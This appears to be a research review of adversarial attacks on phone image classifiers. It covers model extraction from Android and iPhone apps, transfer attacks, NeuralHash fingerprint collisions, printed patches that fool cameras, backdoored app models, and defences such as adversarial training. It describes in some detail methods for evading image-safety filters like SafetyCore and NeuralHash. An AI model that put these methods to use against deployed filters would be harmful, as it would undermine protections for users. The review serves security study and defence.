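### Getting the altered image into someone's app

An attacker who has the model still doesn't control the pictures that other people show to the app, since users normally choose these themselves. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider this the main practical obstacle to adversarial attacks on phone models. An attacker could instead modify the app and persuade people to install the altered version, but the researchers consider this impractical and detectable once the app is on users' phones.

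How serious this obstacle is depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to mislead an app on their own phone, for example to pass an identity check, already controls the input. A messaging app also processes pictures that other people send. The 2025 attack on Google's SafetyCore, which made Google Messages blur harmless pictures, used this kind of input. But with a skin cancer app, the attacker would have to replace or alter the user's photo before the model received it.

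Several newer attacks modify the app or its model instead of relying only on a changed image. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes BARWM, which adds a backdoor to a model extracted from an app. The model then misclassifies images that contain a hidden pattern, which differs for each image and is too faint to notice. Huang, Zheng and colleagues also describe TYPHON, which rewrites selected weights without any training, and an attack that changes the app's code for resizing, rotating or normalising pictures. All three attacks require the victim to run a modified model or app, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well adversarial images work against an unmodified app.

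No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a large set of adversarial images through an unmodified Android app on a phone and reported a success rate. The closest evidence is the SafetyCore test, which used three pictures, and the screenshots from 2022.

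## What is known about Core ML models on iPhones?

Core ML models seem about as easy to fool as the same models on Android, but there is much less evidence about Core ML. In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) made adversarial images using the Android versions of ten models. About 70% of the images also fooled the Core ML versions. They don't say what device ran the Core ML models.

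Researchers have studied one Apple vision network, NeuralHash, in more depth. It comes with Apple's operating systems and gives each picture a fingerprint instead of a label. In tests on servers, researchers with access to its weights could change almost any picture's fingerprint and could usually make it match that of an unrelated picture.

### How often an iPhone app shares its Android model

Hu and colleagues collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022. They downloaded 2,312 top free apps from Apple's store and found 205 more by searching for typical uses of machine learning, such as barcode scanning. The other 390 were iPhone versions of Android apps that contained models. The researchers searched the apps for the file types of 15 frameworks and kept only files they could load and run on random data. This left 1,883 models in 334 apps.

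Only 8% of the top free apps contained a model, compared with 27% of the apps chosen for their Android versions. The sample therefore probably overstates how often iPhone and Android apps share models.

Of the models whose framework the researchers confirmed, 37% used Core ML, 23% TensorFlow Lite and 19% TensorFlow. An attacker can therefore use methods developed for Android's TensorFlow Lite files on many iPhone apps. In a random sample of 68 apps with 420 models, only 46 models classified images, while 68 beautified photos and 48 located objects.

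Companies often use different models on iPhone and Android. Of the 334 Android versions, 125 had entirely different models, 68 had no model on the phone, 21 shared some models with the iPhone version and 22 shared all of them. These groups add up to 236 apps, and Hu and colleagues don't account for the other 98.

Of the 1,883 iPhone models, 332 (17.6%) had an Android twin with the same structure and weights. In 270 of these pairs, both apps used the same framework. In the other 62, the Android app used TensorFlow Lite and the iPhone app used Core ML. Hu and colleagues give 17.6% as the share of iPhone models that an attacker can reach through an Android twin. For Core ML the share is only about 10% (62 of 638 models), because Core ML doesn't run on Android and so can't be in the 270 same-framework pairs.

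To find out why the models differed, three app developers examined 226 iPhone models and looked for their Android equivalents. The Android app ran a different model on the phone in 58 cases, lacked the feature in 55, used the same model in 45 and ran a model on a server in 34. In 24 cases, the Android developer had obfuscated or encrypted the model, and 10 cases remained unexplained. Hu and colleagues suggest that separate teams often build the two versions and choose whichever framework is most convenient.

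The 24 protected models suggest that an attacker could also use an iPhone app to learn about a model that is protected on Android. The developer of the photo app EnhanceFox obfuscated its Android models, but the researchers found Core ML files for the same function in the iPhone version. If the two versions share weights, an attacker could get them from the iPhone app.

### An attack through the Android version

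Hu and colleagues attacked ten Core ML models that had close counterparts in Android apps. They read the weights from each Android model, rebuilt the network layer by layer in PyTorch and ran ten attacks on the rebuilt version to produce adversarial images. They tested these images on the original Android model and on the Core ML model. Like the attacks on rebuilt Android models, this is a transfer attack with a surrogate that should be almost identical to the target.

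Seven of the ten models classified pictures, for example by bird species, type of document or whether they contained nudity. Two detected boxes, and one divided pictures into regions. The paper gives the number of images per model as 10 in one place and 20 in another, but all the individual success rates are multiples of one tenth, which fits 10. Before the attacks, the researchers checked that the apps recognised the original images, so ordinary mistakes shouldn't have inflated the results. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave a wrong answer and three doctoral students judged that the change was hard to notice.

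| Attack on the rebuilt Android model | Success on the Android model | Success on the Core ML model |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping-Aware Noise | 85% | 84% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 71% | 70% |
| Boundary | 70% | 69% |
| DeepFool | 69% | 69% |
| Average of all ten attacks | 72% | 70% |

The paper's introduction gives the average success rate on Core ML as 75%, but the detailed results support 70%. For comparison, Hu and colleagues also tried the method from the 2021 Android study, which attacks similar public models. It succeeded 34% of the time on the eight models for which they found a public match, while the attack through the Android version averaged 69% on the same eight.

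Even the Boundary attack and DeepFool, whose images usually lie close to the decision boundary, worked almost as well on Core ML as on Android. The Core ML models therefore probably computed almost the same function as the Android ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the small losses to changes made during conversion and to apps that used different model versions on the two platforms. The bird-identification app Merlin, for instance, had version 17 of one model on Android and version 18 on the iPhone.

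The success rates are only rough estimates. If an attack succeeds on 70 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 60% to 78%. The perturbation sizes are also unclear, because Hu and colleagues list strengths of 0.02 for FGSM, 8 for PGD and 20 for Clipping-Aware Noise without units. The rule that changes must be hard to see may explain why attacks on an almost exact copy failed more than a quarter of the time.

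It is uncertain whether any of the Core ML models ran on an iPhone. The account of the tests doesn't name a phone, iOS version or processor, and Core ML also runs on Macs. The results therefore can't show whether the different arithmetic of an iPhone's graphics or neural processor would change the outcome.

Hu and colleagues entered altered pictures into two iPhone apps. Gradient, an app that finds celebrity lookalikes, changed its answer for one picture from male to female. Smart Bird ID identified an Australian magpie as a satin bowerbird. These two examples show that altered pictures can still cause errors after an app's own processing, but not how often this happens.

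Hu and colleagues probably used about 100 original images in their whole experiment, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested up to 10,000 images per classifier in their study of Android models.

### Whether Core ML hides a model's weights

According to Pastuszak, an attacker can take an unencrypted compiled Core ML model from the app's package or its storage on the phone and inspect it, though this takes some reverse engineering. The weights are harder to read than those in a TensorFlow Lite file, but they aren't secret. Hu and colleagues attacked the Android versions because they considered Core ML a "gray-box" format, in which outsiders can read a model's structure but not its trained weights. This overstates how well the format protects the weights.

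Researchers have recovered all the weights of Apple's NeuralHash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and rebuilt it in PyTorch, which gave them gradients. They checked their version against a separately extracted copy on 100,000 images, and the fingerprints differed by one bit in total. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, later extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2. NeuralHash is part of the operating system, so this is only indirect evidence about the models in apps, but it shows that closed Apple software doesn't by itself keep a network's weights secret.

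Encryption gives more protection, but it is optional. Pastuszak found that Xcode, Apple's development tool, encrypts the compiled model with AES-128, a standard cipher. Xcode uploads the key to Apple's server, and the app downloads it on first launch. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, then decrypts the model on the device.

Someone who copies an encrypted model out of an app can't read its structure or weights. Pastuszak couldn't recover the decryption key, because Apple had heavily obfuscated the code that requests and stores it. An attacker in the same position couldn't rebuild the network in PyTorch and run PGD on it.

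The protection doesn't cover the model's predictions. Pastuszak attached a debugger to a running app, supplied his own inputs and controlled the predictions. He didn't try to make adversarial images, but this access is enough for a black-box attack.

Encrypting the model on the iPhone also doesn't help if the developer leaves the same weights unprotected in the Android app. An attacker can use the Android version to make the adversarial images, as Hu and colleagues did, without decrypting anything. Their results may not cover encrypted models, however, because they kept only model files that they could load and run, and an encrypted file would probably have failed that test.

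### How NeuralHash turns a picture into a fingerprint

Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, a function designed to give pictures that look alike the same or similar fingerprints. Under the plan, a user's device would compute a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare it with fingerprints from child-protection organisations.

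Schneier (2021) noted in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that the NeuralHash network was already present in iOS 14.3. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar built a tool to convert the network to the ONNX format. Cory Cornelius then used this work to create two images with the same fingerprint.

NeuralHash first scales a picture to 360 by 360 pixels. A modified MobileNetV3, from the same family of small networks as many phone classifiers, reduces the picture to a list z of 128 numbers. The system combines these numbers in 96 different ways, using a fixed list of weights bᵢ for each, and keeps only the signs:

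yᵢ = bᵢ · z

bit i = 1 if yᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose z had only two numbers, 0.30 and −0.25, and both weights for one bit were 1. Then y would be 0.05 and the bit would be 1. If a perturbation changed the second number to −0.31, y would become −0.01 and the bit would change to 0.

Changing a fingerprint resembles an untargeted attack on a classifier, because any other result will do, and only one of the 96 signs has to change. Forcing a match with a particular fingerprint resembles a targeted attack but is stricter, because all 96 signs must be right. A targeted attack on an ordinary classifier only has to give one label the highest score.

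### Changing a fingerprint and forcing a match

Struppek and colleagues attacked their PyTorch copy of NeuralHash on servers with Nvidia graphics cards. Taking the sign of a number hides the gradient, as rounding does. To change a fingerprint, the researchers replaced the sign step with a smooth S-shaped curve during the attack. To force a match, they worked on the numbers yᵢ directly and minimised

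(1/96) · Σ max(0, −tᵢ · yᵢ) − λ · SSIM

Here tᵢ is 1 if the target fingerprint has a 1 in position i, and −1 if it has a 0. The first part adds a penalty for every yᵢ with the wrong sign and is zero when all the signs are right. SSIM measures the structural similarity between the altered picture and the original, and equals 1 when they are identical. λ sets how much SSIM counts.

The target fingerprints came from 20,580 photographs of dogs, which stood in for Apple's secret database. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the researchers chose the closest dog fingerprint as the target. If fingerprints were random, even the closest would typically differ in almost 30 of the 96 bits. The table gives the results for matching the target and for three ways of changing at least one bit of the picture's fingerprint.

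| Attack | Success rate | Average steps | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the fingerprint, using any pixels | 100% | 5 | 0.9999 |
| Change it, using only pixels along edges | 99.95% | 150 | 0.9996 |
| Change it, using as few pixels as possible | 98.21% | 3,095 | 0.9989 |
| Match a dog's fingerprint | 90.81% | 1,190 | 0.9647 |

The attack designed to change as few pixels as possible changed an average of 21.5 out of 129,600. Altering pictures to match the fingerprint of a dog picture left more visible traces. Most of these altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous.

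Struppek and colleagues don't give the scale of their perturbation sizes, but the constants in their similarity formula suggest pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 1.1 levels when they could alter any pixel to change a fingerprint, and about 80 levels when they forced a match. If they instead used the network's input scale of −1 to 1, both figures would be half as large. Saving the picture could then erase much of the smaller change, which would be only about half a level.

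A change of one bit might not have been enough to avoid detection. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out that, according to Apple's documents, the planned system would also have accepted near matches. Struppek and colleagues also tested larger changes and could alter more than half of the bits in every fingerprint, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.96 between the original and altered images.

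These weaknesses also affect image hashing functions other than Apple's. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, had already used gradients to force matches for nearly every pair of images they tried, with both neural networks and older hash functions. By attacking a point before the final output, they could also make matches that transferred between network architectures or fingerprint lengths.

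The NeuralHash results suggest that a small Apple vision network is no harder to attack than others once the attacker has its weights. They don't show how often an attack would fool Apple's on-device detection of sensitive images, the closest equivalent to Google's SafetyCore, because Apple's detector classifies what a picture contains, while NeuralHash only compares it with known pictures.

### Blending pictures without gradients

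An attacker who can compute fingerprints doesn't need NeuralHash's weights. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, mixed each picture x with an unrelated picture x₀:

x′ = αx + (1 − α)x₀

The method blended each original image with a second picture. It searched for the largest α, the original's share of the blend, that still changed the fingerprint, which kept the result as close to the original as possible. In one example α was 0.95, so the new image was 95% petrol pump and 5% cassette player. A 5% blend can change a pixel value by at most about 13 levels. The method changed the fingerprint for all 10,000 pairs tested, with an average SSIM of 0.981. In a few cases the second picture was a poor choice, and the SSIM fell below 0.7.

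The attack works because fingerprints change gradually as one picture fades into another. Bhatia and Meng plotted how many bits a blend shared with each of its two sources and got nearly a straight line. An ideal fingerprint would stay the same as long as the picture looked the same, then change completely.

This gradual change also helps an attacker search for a match. Bhatia and Meng started with blends of 250 pictures, kept those whose fingerprints were closest to a target, and repeatedly combined and adjusted them. After 50 rounds, the best blends shared an average of about 80% of their bits with the target, compared with 50% for random fingerprints. None matched exactly, whereas Struppek and colleagues' gradient attack matched more than 90% of the time. Bhatia and Meng's task was also easier, because the blends didn't have to resemble any particular original.

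Bhatia and Meng proposed passing each fingerprint through SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns even a one-bit difference into a completely different output. This made the search for near matches much less effective, because the attacker could no longer tell which blends were getting closer. Bhatia and Meng acknowledge that hashing can't prevent someone from changing a fingerprint. It would also stop Apple from accepting near matches, since similar fingerprints would no longer have similar outputs.

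### Apple's response and later tests

Apple replied in August 2021 that the extracted version wasn't the final one for the scanning system. The company had put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Its engineers also said the system would flag an account only after about 30 matches, so one forced match wouldn't have been enough. An attacker might have sent someone many altered pictures, but human reviewers could still have rejected them.

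Apple abandoned the scanning plan after strong criticism over privacy and security. NeuralHash stayed on Apple devices, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that a new version seems to have appeared on Macs in early 2024. They say Apple hasn't disclosed what it now uses the network for.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for accidental matches, not adversarial ones. They computed fingerprints for 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities and found 12 matches between clearly different pictures, the first after about 70,000 photographs. With an ideal 96-bit fingerprint, the first match would be expected after about 280 trillion. When they heavily blurred the photographs, they found 270 such matches, the first after about 3,100. The new Mac version gave very similar results.

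The two researchers say they were the first to demonstrate exact accidental matches in NeuralHash, but Roboflow, a computer-vision company, had already published some from ImageNet in 2021. Roboflow's author thought that NeuralHash worked better than expected and that its error rate was plausibly similar to Apple's figure. The later study's findings were more negative, perhaps because of the type of picture, as its photographs without people produced no accidental matches. In its unblurred face photographs, 30 of the 96 bits were clearly skewed towards 0 or 1, and some bits were linked to one another, so the fingerprints distinguished far fewer pictures than they should have.

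NeuralHash also failed to produce exact matches for about two thirds of the known duplicate or near-duplicate face photographs. Accepting near matches would have caught more of them but also produced more false matches. Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions.

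## Do adversarial images still work when a phone camera takes the picture?

Some adversarial images still work, but a camera removes many faint perturbations. In the first systematic test, a classifier mislabelled between 7% and 95% of photographed adversarial prints, depending on the attack and the size of the perturbation it allowed. The lowest rate was about the same as for photographs of unaltered prints. Large visible patches survive better, as do perturbations optimised for many views. Most of these experiments used a phone only as a camera and ran the classifier on a computer.

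### What happens between the print and the network

Nearly all the attacks described so far gave the model a prepared file, so the attacker controlled the pixel values. Guyomard and colleagues, for example, sized their pictures to the 224 by 224 pixels that the SafetyCore model takes as input, and advised against saving them as JPEG files because the compression would remove part of the perturbation. An attacker who shows the camera a print, a screen or an object controls only that item, and the phone produces the pixel values.

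The lens mixes light from neighbouring points. If this blur averages four-by-four blocks of printed pixels, a perturbation that randomly moves each pixel value up or down by 8 levels typically changes a block's average by only 2 levels.

The sensor also adds noise. *ISPCloak* (2026) distinguishes shot noise, which depends on the amount of light, from read noise, which doesn't. Shot noise makes a pixel that collects 2,500 electrons on average vary by about √2,500 = 50 electrons between exposures, or 2%. For a pixel value of 128 on a linear brightness scale, that is about 2.6 levels, whereas the perturbations in the 2021 phone experiment were probably about one level.

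An image signal processor (ISP) then turns the sensor's signal into a picture. Most sensor pixels record only one colour, so the ISP estimates the other two from their neighbours. It also corrects colours and lens distortion, and it reduces noise, which can remove a faint perturbation.

If the phone saves the photo as a JPEG, it splits each block of 8 by 8 pixels into coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each. This usually removes more of the perturbation than rounding pixel values for a PNG file does. If the rounding step for a fine pattern is 40, and the perturbation raises that pattern's strength from 0 to 12, the saved strength is 0 again. An app that classifies live camera frames can skip JPEG compression.

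Finally, the app crops and resizes the picture. If a 224-pixel-wide print fills the frame, each pixel the network receives covers about one printed pixel. If the print fills only half the width and height, each network pixel averages about four printed pixels, which halves the typical size of a random perturbation. Moving the phone away can therefore weaken an attack even if the photograph is sharp.

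### Printed images in 2016

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made adversarial images against Inception v3. They used an office printer at 600 dots per inch to print each one beside its unaltered version, then photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5X phone. They held the phone roughly straight in normal indoor light but didn't carefully control the distance or angle.

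QR codes in the corners of each sheet let software find the pictures, straighten them and scale them back to their original size. Inception v3 then classified the corrected pictures on a computer. An ordinary app has no such codes, so the perturbations would normally be more misaligned than they were in this test.

Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM, BIM and a targeted version of BIM that aims for the label the model gives the lowest probability. They limited the change to each pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Each test started with 102 images, but the software discarded up to 10% of them because it couldn't detect the codes.

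For the results in the table, the researchers selected images that the model had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, with a confidence of at least 80%. The figures show the share of these attacked images that the model still mislabelled after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Version of the image | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
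| FGSM | Adversarial | 50.5% | 67.6% | 85.4% | 94.9% |
| FGSM | Unaltered | 11.1% | 18.6% | 22.9% | 18.2% |
| BIM | Adversarial | 19.2% | 22.5% | 35.3% | 40.0% |
| BIM | Unaltered | 6.1% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Least likely label | Adversarial | 6.9% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Least likely label | Unaltered | 7.8% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% |

FGSM clearly survived the camera at every budget. The attack that aimed for the least likely label did not survive at a budget of 2 levels, where the model mislabelled slightly more of the unaltered photographs than of the adversarial ones. The 6.9% in the table is therefore no evidence that any perturbation survived.

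BIM did better than FGSM in the 2021 phone experiment, but FGSM did better when a camera took the picture. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that BIM's repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and are easier to destroy.

At 16 levels, 40.0% of BIM's successes survived among images selected for high confidence, compared with 59.6% when the researchers chose images at random. A wide lead for the wrong label helps against 8-bit rounding, but photographing an image changes the input far more than rounding does. The selection may also have favoured easy pictures, which the model would more readily go back to labelling correctly.

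To separate the causes, Kurakin and colleagues applied one change at a time to 1,000 image files attacked with a budget of 16 levels. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successes of FGSM and BIM. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, as much as 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks. The team didn't test cropping or resizing separately.

They also tested several prints with the TensorFlow camera demo, an app that runs its classifier on the phone. The app recognised an unaltered picture of a washing machine but mislabelled adversarial versions. Since the app used a different model from the one they had attacked, this was a transfer attack through a real camera, without the QR codes. It was only a demonstration, and they report neither a success rate nor the phone they used.

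### How much labels vary without an attacker

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues measured how much classifications differ between phones when the images are not adversarial, in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They mounted five phones, including an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S10, in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. They then ran one MobileNetV2 model, with fixed weights, on all the photographs.

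The model's accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59% to 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the images it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. Its label could also change between photographs from the same phone. The model labelled one Galaxy S10 photograph "bubble" and another, taken about a second later without anyone touching the phone, "water bottle".

Most of the variation seems to come from how phones process and save pictures, not from how they run the network. When the same raw photographs were saved as JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF files, the network labelled 9.66% of them correctly in some formats and wrongly in others. Across three JPEG quality settings, the figure was 7.6%.

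The researchers couldn't switch the phones' image signal processors on and off, so they converted raw photographs with two desktop programs instead, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. For 14.11% of the photographs, the model classified only one of the two versions correctly. Image processing can therefore change many labels, but two desktop programs may differ more or less in how they process images than two phones do. Converting the iPhone's and Samsung's raw photographs in the same way reduced disagreements between the two phones' results by only 11.5% on average, perhaps because the phones had already processed the "raw" files.

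These errors could easily be mistaken for successful attacks. If a model mislabels 25 of 100 photographed adversarial prints and 15 of 100 photographed unaltered ones, the attack has added only about 10 errors. Researchers can't simply subtract the 14% to 17% from every attack's results, because that figure counts any disagreement among five phones. Each test needs its own photographs of the unaltered object, taken with the same phone in the same conditions.

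### Making one perturbation work from many views

Kurakin and colleagues made no attempt to adapt their images to the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, simulated the camera while computing the perturbation. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, searches for an altered image x′ that maximises

E[ log P(target | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ distance( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

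Here x is the original image, t is a random change such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, and E is the average over many such changes. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong label the attacker has chosen. The second penalises visible differences from the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. At each step, the attacker draws new random changes and adjusts the image using the gradient averaged over them.

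Averaging the logarithm of the wrong label's probability penalises perturbations that work from only one view. A perturbation that gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from one angle and 1% from another scores about −2.3. One that reaches 60% from both angles scores about −0.5, so it ranks higher in the search.

Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 flat images in simulation, with rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes in size and brightness, and added noise. Inception V3 gave the wrong label they had chosen in 96.4% of the random views. They then designed adversarial surface patterns for two 3D-printed objects, simulating any rotation, brightness between half and twice the original, and errors in the printed colours.

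The researchers took 100 photographs of each object. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of them, gave another wrong label in 16% and classified it correctly in 2%. For the baseball, it gave the target label, "espresso", in 59%, another wrong label in 31% and the correct one in 10%. It had classified the unaltered prints correctly in every photograph, so ordinary camera errors can't explain these results. The classifier was again Inception V3, not a model converted for phones.

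A wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. On the researchers' scale of visible difference, the simulated 3D objects needed changes about 100 times as large as the flat images did. The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range. Some later attacks therefore simulate the ISP as well. *ISPCloak* describes two of these, one for projected light and one for printed patches.

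### Patches and the apps that saw them

An adversarial patch can be printed as a sticker for a physical attack. The attacker limits the patch's area rather than how much each pixel changes. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised one with Athalye and colleagues' method, but also varied the background picture and the patch's position so that the patch wouldn't depend on a particular scene. When they placed a printed patch next to a banana, the server model VGG16's classification changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%.

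They attribute this to classifiers having to choose one label even when a picture contains several things. The classifier learns to pick out the most prominent thing, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. *TPatch* (2024) adds that patches tolerate rotation and scaling.

High contrast also helps patches survive being photographed. Averaging neighbouring pixels can cancel a random pattern of plus and minus 8 levels, but it barely affects the middle of a large area that is 100 levels brighter than before. The drawback is that people can see the patch, though they may take it for decoration.

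Brown and colleagues also showed their printed patch to Demitasse, an image-recognition app for the iPhone. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't designed it for this app or adjusted its colours for printing. They give no success rate and don't say whether the app's model ran on the phone or on a server. The TensorFlow demonstration is stronger evidence about a classifier on a phone, although it used faint perturbations rather than a patch.

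Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021), in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, tried to make patches blend into their surroundings. They attached a patch to each of five traffic signs and photographed the signs with an iPhone XS Max from five angles and three distances of up to 3 metres. Despite the paper's title, the phone only took the photographs, and a PyTorch version of Inception V3 classified them.

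The classifier recognised the signs in 67 of 75 photographs without patches and 34 of 75 with them, so the patches account for a net 33 of the 41 errors in the patched photographs. A second set of patches, designed to make the signs look like a pole, succeeded in 26 of 75 photographs. The untargeted attack was much less effective after printing and photographing: when the researchers inserted the patches into image files instead, it fooled the same classifier 99.58% of the time. The same digital patches fooled MobileNetV2 90.46% of the time, but that test did not include photographs of printed patches.

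### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from inside a car with an iPhone 15 Pro. A person detector found the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when the A4 sheet they wore was blank, but not when it carried the adversarial patch. The blank sheet served as a control, showing that covering part of the body did not by itself hide the person. The result concerns a detector, which must locate people, rather than an image classifier.

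In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), the attacker uses a phone's screen rather than its camera, displaying a patch to avoid recognition by a separate face-recognition camera. A screen avoids the colour errors of printing, and the attacker can change the patch or its brightness on the spot.

Printed attacks still work less well at a distance. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed adversarial traffic signs against a sign classifier, and the success rate fell as the camera moved away. The signs were printed on A4 paper, which made them much smaller than real signs and probably made the loss at a given distance worse.

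*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a small trial with a patch optimised only in simulation. A detector mistook the original bottle for a chair from 40 centimetres and for a television monitor from 50 centimetres at a slight angle. With two other bottles, at 54 centimetres, it still labelled them "bottle" but put the box in the wrong place. If only a changed label counts, as it would for a classifier, the patch worked in two of the four conditions, but four conditions are too few to estimate a success rate.

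### Changing the app's preparation of the photo

An attacker can also alter the app's code instead of the scene. *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) identifies three common steps in how apps prepare a photograph: resizing it, correcting its rotation and dividing its colour values by 255. The preprocessing attack it introduces changes the width, height or rotation that the app passes on. The attack requires no knowledge of the network and leaves the model file unchanged, but the victim has to install a modified copy of the app, for instance from an unofficial app store.

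Sang and colleagues collected 517 Android apps with TensorFlow Lite models, of which 320 used ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made vision functions. They inserted their code into 261 of those 320 apps, or 81.56%. They call these apps successfully attacked, but the percentage measures how often they could insert the code, not how often a model gave a wrong answer.

They changed the rotation value in two apps, after which one no longer detected faces and the other no longer separated a person from the background. Neither task is image classification. Larger width and height values also slowed face detection on a test phone. Unlike an adversarial image, the altered code affects every photograph the user takes, so the user is likely to notice that the app has stopped working.

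## Which defences fit on a phone, and how much do they help?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images, is the best-supported defence for a model that runs on a phone. It doesn't make the model larger or slower, and its benefit survives 8-bit quantisation unless the developer afterwards retrains the network on ordinary images. But it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and attacks still succeed on many images. Encryption, obfuscation and protected hardware are meant to keep the model from the attacker. They don't make the classifier more robust, and someone who can run the app can still train a surrogate model on its outputs.

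### Adversarial training before and after quantisation

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the worst version of each image within a perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As in FGSM, θ stands for the weights and J for the loss, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible, so training approximates it with several PGD steps against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Training happens on the server, and with seven PGD steps, each update needs seven extra backward passes.

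Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, measured how quantisation affects such a network. They attacked a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 8 pixel levels. The experiment didn't involve a phone. The table gives the accuracy of 8-bit networks made in different ways.

| Training before quantisation | Quantisation | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
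|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Post-training | 91.98% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | Post-training | 76.95% | 46.58% |
| Adversarial | Quantisation-aware, on ordinary images | 90.48% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial | Quantisation-aware, on adversarial images | 77.41% | 47.36% |
| Ordinary | Quantisation-aware, on adversarial images | 67.23% | 36.89% |
| None (random weights) | Quantisation-aware, on adversarial images | 74.41% | 46.79% |

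Rounding an adversarially trained network to 8 bits did not reduce its accuracy under attack, which was 46.43% for the float version. Gradient masking by the rounding probably doesn't explain this robustness, because the same attack reduced the accuracy of the 8-bit network without adversarial training to zero. The protection is still limited, since PGD fooled the protected network on about 39% of the images it had labelled correctly, and a stronger attack would probably fool it on more. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 15 percentage points.

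The third row shows a risk for developers who follow Google's advice to try quantisation-aware training when post-training quantisation reduces accuracy too much. If they retrain on ordinary images, accuracy on unaltered images rises by more than 13 points, but nearly all the robustness disappears. An ordinary accuracy test would show only the improvement. The same retraining without any rounding left the float network at 0.00% under attack, so rounding isn't the cause.

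Training for robustness and integer arithmetic together avoids this, but it gained less than one point over quantising the adversarially trained network afterwards. For an 8-bit model, that gain hardly justifies training for seven times as long, the figure Li and colleagues calculate. They also tried a method that needs less computation, in which the quantised network learns from a robust one without new adversarial images. With a tenth of the training data, it reached 77.35% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.10% under attack.

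Much coarser rounding can undo adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the weights had very few bits, especially on handwritten digits. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) reports regaining much of the robustness by giving selected layers extra bits. Li and colleagues saw no such loss at 4 bits, so the problem seems unlikely to affect the 8-bit models that phones usually run.

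In the DIVA experiments, adversarial training also made it harder to fool the quantised copy without fooling the server's original.

### Six defences on microcontroller models

*David and Goliath* tested four training methods and two input filters on its three small networks. PGD adversarial training is the method described above. Ensemble adversarial training takes its adversarial images from other classifiers, which takes less computation. Sinkhorn adversarial training adds a different measure of the distance between clean and perturbed images. Defensive distillation trains a teacher network, then trains a student on the teacher's softened probabilities. The researchers trained the float networks and quantised them afterwards. The table shows how accurate the 8-bit networks were without an attack.

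| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Detecting people | Coffee diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8% | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6% | 74.8% | 97.4% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 81.3% | 77.9% | 95.1% |
| Feature Squeezing (filter) | 83.0% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Pixel Defend (filter) | 84.9% | Not tested | Not tested |

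The accuracy lost to a defence depends on the task. PGD adversarial training lowered the person-detection network's accuracy by 12.5 points and the coffee network's by only one. The 96.6% for Feature Squeezing looks doubtful, because a filter that discards detail is unlikely to improve a network's accuracy by more than five points.

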